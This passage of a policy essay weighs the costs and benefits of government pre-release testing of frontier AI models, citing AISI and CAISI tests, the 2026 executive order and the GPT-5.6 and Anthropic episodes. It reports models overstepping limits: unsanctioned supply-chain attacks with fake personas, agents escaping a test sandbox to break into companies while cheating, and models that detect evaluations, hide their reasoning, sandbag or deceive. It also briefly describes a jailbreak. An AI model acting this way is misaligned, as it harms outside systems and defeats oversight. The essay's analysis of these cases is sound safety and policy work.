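The newest range is closer to a real target because its designers had the network's security reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, OpenAI's two strongest, solved the range with their safeguards off. AISI published the result on December 1, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the public learned of it too late to affect the launch.

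### Attacks that nobody asked for

A model may also do harm without being told to. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, and watched whether it would attack outside software projects to do so. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did could reach a real system.

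In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, though on a smaller set of tests. Typically, Astra wrote malicious code for a project and invented people to submit it. Sometimes these invented people first contributed harmless code to build trust, or praised each other's work. In some runs Astra argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

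OpenAI had run a similar test, with the opposite result. It gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and placed decoy targets nearby to see whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the company's "most aligned model to date," partly because it never touched the decoys.

| Test, with safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
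|---|---|---|
| AISI: full attack on an outside software project | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attempt to attack a decoy | 56% | 0% |

The new model looked much safer than the old one in OpenAI's test and much less safe in AISI's. One likely reason is that OpenAI designed its test after a break-in by its own agents that July, and had also been training Astra to stay within its authorized scope. A model can learn to behave well in the situations its developer has thought of and still misbehave in others. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, to explain how the decoy test related to training and to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

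This disagreement is the best evidence in the Astra case that outside testing adds something even when the developer tests carefully. It doesn't prove that Astra was more dangerous than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehavior. In AISI's test, Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, but the only answer it got was an automatic message to use its best judgment, and a real user might well have said no.

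AISI also found a partial remedy that took little effort. In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, it told the model more plainly that anything not listed was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

### What developers did with the results

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and AISI published its attack figures on September 28. The public version came with classifiers and a monitor that stops activity it flags as unauthorized, so the 29.2 percent figure does not apply to that version. But customers had the model for 25 days before they could read that a government tester had seen it attack outsiders in more than a quarter of runs. An approval regime would have required someone to decide before launch whether the safeguards were good enough to offset this behavior.

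There is clearer evidence from the year before that testers improved a product. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so the repair time, *F* in the first section's formula, was close to zero.

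Testing can help even if nobody changes the model, because it gives the government time to prepare. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes how poorly prepared the government was for Mythos and GPT-5.5. The White House put together a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. An earlier warning might have helped national security considerably, and the government wouldn't need the power to block a release to get one.

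### How many days testers have had

Outside testers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and has sometimes been less than a week. Developers' own testing time also varies. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI spent over six months testing GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had since cut testers' time from months to days, under pressure to keep up with competitors. The reported cut weakens Lyons's argument that reputation and commercial interest make companies test enough, since commercial interest also gives them a reason to hurry.

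Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants a mandatory 30-day review. Rasser argues that most of it would run alongside tests developers already do. The release of GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of the delay this would cause. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking ability, the top level on OpenAI's own scale, and it released the model 27 days later. A 30-day review starting on August 7 would have delayed the launch by 3 days.

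But OpenAI spent those weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards and didn't announce that they were adequate until September 1. Reviewers who waited for the finished safeguards would have taken until October 1, a delay of 28 days. At the first section's invented price of $50 million per day of delay, the first schedule costs $150 million and the second $1.4 billion. So the overhead of a 30-day rule depends heavily on whether reviewers will start with an unfinished product and then check only what changed.

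### CAISI's budget, and how a deadline becomes a queue

CAISI has roughly 30 staff. Published figures for its budget differ because they cover different periods. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a federal modernization fund lent it another $10 million spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half the loan makes the $15 million a year that IFP and Sexton cite. Rasser's figure of about $30 million is the total since 2024.

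Nobody who has estimated the cost of the work thinks this is enough. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger center with its own secure computing facilities.

| Annual budget | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | CAISI in fiscal 2026, counting half the loan | IFP |
| $26 million | Basic tests of new American and foreign models | IFP |
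| $27 million | The White House's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI on readiness | IFP |
| $67 million to $155 million | The larger center, after $155 million to $275 million in setup costs | FAS |
| At least $100 million | A CAISI able to support mandatory vetting | Sexton |

The administration's request would therefore fund little more than IFP's minimal version. The White House drew up the request before Mythos appeared. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, also supports $100 million.

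Rasser puts CAISI's funding at about a tenth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies around $300 million for AISI if the comparison covers the same years. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

A shortage of staff matters more when testing is mandatory than when it is voluntary. CAISI can now choose which models to test and how thoroughly, but a rule that covers every frontier model would take away that choice. Suppose, hypothetically, that the law requires a decision within 30 days, that CAISI has enough staff for two review teams, that a proper review takes a team 30 days, and that developers submit three models a month. The backlog would grow by one model a month. After six months, six models would be waiting, and the next developer to submit one would wait three months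 for a review to start and 120 days in total for a decision.

If the law instead lets a developer release its model when the deadline passes, as in OpenAI's blueprint, no queue forms. Either developers release a third of the models without a review, or the teams review every model but spend 20 days on each instead of 30.

Reviewers need more staff than an average month requires, because developers launch models in bursts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its safety documentation on September 22, and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. That schedule covered four models in about two months. The spare capacity needed for such bursts can look wasteful in a quiet month.

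Yet this part of the overhead is the cheapest to remove. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would cost taxpayers $69 million a year. At $50 million a day, a single developer loses more than that in a day and a half of waiting. Given these costs, anyone worried about delay should probably want the money in place before a mandatory rule begins. Castro opposes approval and Sexton supports it, but both want a better-funded CAISI. Hiring may be harder than funding. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead, of which only $195,000 is salary, and senior researchers would need more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows.

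### What safety work costs developers

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require large frontier developers to assess severe risks, document how they manage them and report serious incidents. But they are poor guides to the cost of an approval regime, because neither makes a developer wait for a permit, which was the expensive part of the worked example. Anthropic's proposed rule would start to apply to companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI development. For a company at that threshold, the invented $20 million bill for compliance paperwork would be 2 percent of the research budget, which also has to cover training runs.

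OpenAI provides a more solid figure, for monitoring that no law required. After the July break-in, the company began running detectors on the internal activity of its strongest models during training and testing, with automated investigators to follow up anything suspicious. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, or about $20 million for every $100 million of monitored computing.

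OpenAI also imposed delays on itself. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

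Then, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. The company's head of safety systems explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Lyons could reasonably say this case supports his position. A company facing strong competition gave up a finished product because of its own tests, without a regulator forcing it to. A review that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra would have added no delay, since OpenAI was not going to release the model.

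But it also undermines the claim that delays of this size are ruinous. Within about three months, OpenAI accepted a two-week pause, a longer hold on its biggest training run and the loss of a model. By December 1, AISI had published tests of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a leading company can withstand these self-imposed setbacks, the United States is unlikely to lose its lead because a well-run review adds a few days. A smaller company with only one model might not survive the same setbacks.

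OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company. It then expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training and testing. The company learned where its safeguards were weak through an accident, which is a risky way to find out.

### Can a model pass by recognizing the test?

Critics of approval say that a government test gives false assurance. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

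Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured how often OpenAI's models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be undergoing a safety evaluation. According to Forkast, a news site, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16 percent of samples and an earlier version of GPT-5.5 in 43 percent. The newer model may have detected evaluations less often, or detected them just as often without writing it down. The second possibility is worrying because testers rely on this written reasoning to understand why a model acts as it does. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the company's monitors didn't detect it.

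That last result shows what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol without such instructions. Still, because of that result, a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for earlier models.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. AISI warned that Astra may have attacked partly because it realized the software projects were fake. A regulator could then block a model that would have behaved well with real targets. Cheating also distorts scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so some may have scored well without the skill being tested.

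Events on the real internet that summer suggest that the behavior seen in the simulated attacks also occurs outside simulation. In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 percent), and the tenth was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). Sol's rate in the later simulation was 6.3 percent, but the two rates can't be compared precisely because the July figure rests on one run and the July count includes lesser actions than a full attack. AISI also isn't sure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

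When a model builds a working attack in a test, testers learn that it can, but when it doesn't, they learn only that it didn't under those conditions, with that budget and in the time they had. Sexton accepts this and describes clearance as an assessment, not a scientific fact. False assurance is a danger if a permit makes companies and customers less careful, or if it protects the developer from lawsuits. That danger is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release, but a weak reason not to test it beforehand, because an untested model gives no better assurance.

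### The break-ins of summer 2026

The worst incidents of the year happened before any release approval requirement would have applied. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

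The agents were trying to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks left each other messages through a shared software service, pooled what they learned and looked for the answers elsewhere. One OpenAI team had seen some of this behavior in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI's security monitoring detected the agents on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

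The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so no reviewer would have examined it under a rule that applies only to releases. Even a review of OpenAI's products might have found little wrong, because the company believes the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in, which happened in a test with weaker safeguards.

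In AISI's accident, the testing itself created the danger. The institute had switched off the models' classifiers and deliberately given them internet access, both common practice at the time. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

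The institute blamed some of its own choices for the agents' misbehavior. It hadn't monitored the agents specifically as they worked or told them to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go out of bounds to finish the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Critics can fairly count the security risk as part of the overhead, because every mandatory review puts a powerful model, often with its safeguards off, on one more organization's computers, where it might escape or someone might steal it. AISI now restricts internet access more tightly and is introducing live monitoring of its tests. IFP made its $84 million estimate in May, before the accidents, and containment this strict will probably add to that figure.

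The break-ins also show that checking models only at release is too late. A development license could have covered OpenAI's research model, though it would have caused longer delays. A rule about how companies use models internally could also have covered it. OpenAI has since introduced a narrower check of its own, which requires an Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's staff can use it. Its use is then restricted for a period before more staff get access.

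## The White House review and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

In the spring of 2026 the federal government drafted a rule for reviewing frontier models, and the overhead objection led to changes in the rule before it took effect. The process began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On May 6 Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order. He wanted models that could create vulnerabilities to reach the public only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026).

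The White House then drafted a much milder order. It set no safety standard for models, and developers could choose whether to take part.

### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade site, reviewed the seven-page draft after it leaked. Under the draft, a developer could give the government a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," organizations that would get it before the public. The time was partly for testing and partly to let defenders use the model to look for security holes in government networks, banks or utilities and close them before attackers had the same tool.

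OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that pushed for a much shorter window of about 14 days, according to PixelMind AI's *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*, a summary of Axios's reporting.

A longer window also means more models under review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. The table applies that pace to each proposed window. Its cost estimates use the invented figures from the first section: 20 days of overlapping in-house testing, $50 million per day of delay, $20 million for compliance and $100 billion for a disaster.

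| Window | Models under review at once | Added delay | Cost per model | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 1 | 0 days | $20 million | 0.02 points |
| 30 days | 2 | 10 days | $520 million | 0.52 points |
| 90 days | 6 | 70 days | $3.52 billion | 3.52 points |

A real 90-day window might have been less of a burden, since 90 days was a maximum and developers could have handed over unfinished models early. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that summer, was the company's best public model for only 56 days before GPT-6 Astra overtook it. A window longer than a model's time as its developer's best public model is a serious burden, and the developers had good reason to resist it.

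The long window also raised a safety concern. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported a worry that developers might be unable to share a model with allied governments' testers during those 90 days. That could have shut out Britain's AISI, which later found a kind of attack by Astra that OpenAI's own decoy test had not revealed.

On May 20 the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, then canceled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks passed on a fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg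 reportedly spoke to Trump as well (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump told reporters that America was leading China, that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, and that the order "could have been a blocker."

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who teach law or run law school programs, accept part of this objection. A developer that takes part in a 90-day review launches later than one that doesn't, and a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one. But they think the security benefits justify these drawbacks, and they doubt that dropping the order would have kept the government out, because officials would have kept getting access through back channels on terms they set case by case. Frazier and Rozenshtein also suggest that large companies may hesitate to use the newest models if they can't judge the models' risks. If that is right, a credible review could speed up adoption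 even though it delays release.

The cancellation lasted twelve days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that the White House could not put off an order forever because their models were only getting more powerful. On the night of June 1, Trump approved a version with a 30-day window, once he felt that enough of the industry supported it. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

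LaCasse wrote for a privacy professionals' association that the signed order "virtually mirrors" the draft apart from the number of days. The overhead objection therefore led to a maximum 60 days shorter but few other changes. The draft already included the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

Shortening the window left less time to fix the weaknesses that a new model exposes. A small hospital or a local utility may well need more than 30 days, and the draft would have allowed them more time.

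### What section 3 of the order does

Executive Order 14409 deals with the review of models in its third section. The text that the White House issued sets up this process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with other offices, create a classified benchmark that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
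2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
3. A developer may ask whether a model that it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

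The order's 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though news reports often described them as the time before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can then have exclusive access, so a developer could comply fully and still launch to the public 90 days after handing the model over.

The order gives officials no power to stop a release if the tests go badly. It also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. On paper, testing is voluntary, which is the mildest kind of regime. According to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative website NewsBusters, Sacks praised the signed version and answered fears of an "FDA for AI" by saying that it "expressly forbids" new licensing.

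That overstates what the clause does. It stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a license, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws, such as export controls. Under section 5, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer that came under a licensing system in practice could not sue on the basis of this clause.

The review is also narrow, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking skills would not be covered, although CAISI's task force also looks for biological and chemical dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the window may be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive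 details of many models would become a target for spies and criminals, a risk that critics of approval seldom mention.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worried more about the NSA director's discretion. He called the order "a step in the right direction" in an interview for *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), but feared that the government could use the order's vague criteria against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

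Early access protects the country only if someone fixes the vulnerabilities the model finds. Section 2 of the order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse by July 2 to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Company participation in the clearinghouse is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its fiscal 2027 budget.

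### Thirteen days

The agencies had until August 1 to set up the review process, but OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in June. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House. On June 24 he spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

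Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, then asked the company to start by releasing GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

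OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna) to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. The companies could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI kept the models out of ChatGPT during the preview and announced no date for a general release.

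On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI announced the launch date that night, and on July 9 anyone could use the models.

The staged release lasted 13 days. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman as writing on the first day that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. By his account, the staged release delayed the open launch by the full 13 days.

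The government's request may have delayed the release by less than thirteen days. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that people were to spend two more weeks attacking the model's safeguards before launch. If OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, the government's request caused almost no delay. But OpenAI may have planned to run the tests alongside a public release, and Altman's statement about the intended launch is more direct evidence. Thirteen days is the best estimate of the delay and also the upper limit.

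The public release of GPT-5.6 was delayed by the stage in which only selected partners had the model, and the order puts no limit on that stage. The dispute in May over 90, 30 or 14 days concerned the earlier stage, when the government has a model before partners do. Officials had been previewing GPT-5.6 for about a month while OpenAI prepared its launch, and according to Altman that month did not change the release date. A future rule that caps only the government's own review could therefore leave most of the delay uncapped.

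### What the delay cost

OpenAI did not estimate its lost revenue when it announced the preview. A 13-day delay would cost $650 million at the first section's hypothetical price of $50 million per day, or $130 million at $10 million per day. OpenAI would have lost less than its total sales for that period, because it was still selling GPT-5.5 and had some customers for the new models.

Shares of SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell when news of the staged release came out. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) covers both that news and the news that OpenAI might postpone its stock market listing to 2027. The two came out at the same time, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall came from the review.

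The delay also cost customers money, even if OpenAI eventually recovered its own sales. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. For 13 days, businesses outside the group of partners had to pay about twice as much as they otherwise would have for that level of performance.

A 13-day delay is long relative to the short commercial life of a model. If OpenAI had launched to the public on June 26, Sol would have been its best public model for 69 days, until Astra appeared on September 3. The delay took up 19 percent of that period. The seven-month wait described earlier took about the same share of a pioneering medical device's time alone on the market. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had strong rivals throughout and kept selling Sol after September.

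OpenAI also lost ground to its competitors. In late June the government lifted the export controls that had forced Anthropic to withdraw two rival models, so Anthropic could sell them again at least nine days before GPT-5.6's general release. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week as GPT-5.6.

These examples don't show that the United States lost any of its lead over China, because the companies that benefited from OpenAI's wait were all American. A delay that affects one company at a time mostly moves customers from one American developer to another, so it harms the country's lead much less than it harms the company. A rule that delayed every American developer equally would be fairer to OpenAI, but it would also be better evidence for the national security objection.

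### What it bought

CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive," as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported.

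Smillie (2026) points out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman didn't describe the changes. They could have closed a dangerous gap in the safeguards, or they could have been minor. Altman's praise is weak evidence, because OpenAI would have to bring its next model to the same officials. By contrast, outsiders can judge CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI published what the testers found.

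Some of the 13 days would have been useful to OpenAI even without the government's request. Its announcement attributes the limited preview to that request but also cites uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. During the preview, OpenAI wanted to learn how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. A filter that stops criminals may also stop a security engineer testing her own company's network, and a few weeks with cooperative customers is a good time to find such mistakes.

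OpenAI had already done a lot of safety work, including more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on the safeguards, equivalent to running 80 GPUs for a year. A cost-benefit test depends on how much risk remained after that work.

OpenAI's evidence suggested that the risk was moderate. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete, working one on its own. The company concluded that Sol was better at helping people find and fix weaknesses than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If so, each day of restriction held back defenders more than attackers. OpenAI argued against making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from "cyber defenders" as well as from ordinary users.

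Officials had reason not to rely on OpenAI's judgment alone. The company's later test, described in the previous section, partly supports them, because Sol often tried to attack decoy targets. But the order's benchmark is meant to measure a model's hacking ability, and such a benchmark can easily miss a tendency to attack without being asked. Nobody outside the process knows whether CAISI looked for that tendency in June.

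The head start for defenders was also small. Around 20 companies had early access to GPT-5.6, for less than two weeks. Anthropic had voluntarily restricted access to Mythos since April, and on June 2 it gave 150 more organizations access. If a staged release is meant to let vulnerable institutions repair their systems, the number of partners and who they are matter at least as much as how long the early access lasts. OpenAI's announcement did not name the partners.

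### Is it a license?

The administration denied approving anything. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the order's disclaimer and described all testing and meetings as voluntary. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary.

Dean Ball disagrees, objecting that the "informal" licensing regime, which he says began with Mythos, sets no firm limits on the state's power. He doesn't oppose early testing itself, and he and Frazier had earlier proposed a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics also complain that a company kept off the market has no way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI lab, likewise told Fortune that the government was turning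 existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime."

Adam Conner makes the most detailed case, in the Center for American Progress article. He relies on the order of events:

1. On June 2 the president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.
2. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which took them off the market.
3. On June 26 OpenAI replaced its planned open launch with a limited preview because the government had asked it to.
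4. On July 8 came the report that the government had given OpenAI the "green light."

Conner argues that step 2 made the request in step 3 hard to refuse, even though it was called "voluntary", because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that the government considered uncooperative or dangerous.

Conner is probably right about the pressure, though the GPT-5.6 case can't prove it. A company that wants good relations with the government might accept a two-week delay without any threat, and OpenAI was talking to officials about the model before the controls on Anthropic. A developer would have to refuse a delay and launch anyway to test the claim. If it faced no consequences, the White House's description would be accurate. Until a developer tries, a cautious company will wait for a signal from Washington before it launches, so the practical effect on it is close to that of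 a license.

An informal license can impose more overhead than a formal one. Under a licensing law with a 30-day deadline, OpenAI could have told its customers in May when to expect the models. Instead it had to promise a release "in the coming weeks," and it couldn't know which office had the final say. Altman had dealt with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, but the original request came from two other offices. He said that testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick." The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick but hard to understand. Altman said he expected the next release to go more smoothly.

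Conner and Ball therefore share some of the developers' complaints but not their conclusion. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and concedes that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would add procedure, but they would also remove some uncertainty and make it harder for a president to hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through.

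### The framework that few have read

The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews by the August 1 deadline. It would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, White House officials went through the framework with staff from top technology companies.

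Three people who knew the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that the reviews would not apply to open-weight models. The exemption spares many smaller developers the overhead. Open models were less capable than the leading American ones at the time, so the immediate loss of safety was probably small. But since nobody can recall open models once they are released, the exemption will become harder to defend as they improve.

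In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had shown it to selected companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source ones. The organizations argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

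A developer that has read the framework knows what reviewers will ask for and can prepare the material while it finishes the model. One that hasn't may have to wait for officials to reply before it can start. If the review takes 30 days and the informed developer can overlap 20 of them with its own testing, it waits 10 days, while the uninformed developer waits all 30. For a startup whose release is worth $100,000 a day, those 20 extra days would cost $2 million, on top of compliance spending. A startup is also less likely to get a meeting with the commerce secretary or be able to station experts in Washington.

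However, the harm falls on a fairly small group. Startups whose models are far below the threshold don't need the framework yet, and startups that publish their weights are reportedly exempt. The most affected companies are those that keep their models closed and are about to reach the frontier, and these are the competitors a healthy market most needs. Exempt developers have a milder version of the same problem, since officials could change an unpublished exemption without notice.

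On September 10 CBS News reported that the framework was still not public. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a concern critics of the draft had raised in May.

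The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, not for the framework. If the government published the benchmark's hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses officials consider most serious. The White House could still publish which kinds of model the review covers, what a developer must submit, how long each stage may last, who decides and how a company can object. Similar guidance sped up the FDA's device reviews, and here it would also remove much of the large developers' advantage.

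## The 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI heard from the government before it launched GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had to withdraw two models it had already released. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, came out on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. By Friday night, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

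### From a jailbreak report to a worldwide shutdown

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one for Fable 5. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about 24 hours.

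At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its less capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

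David Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

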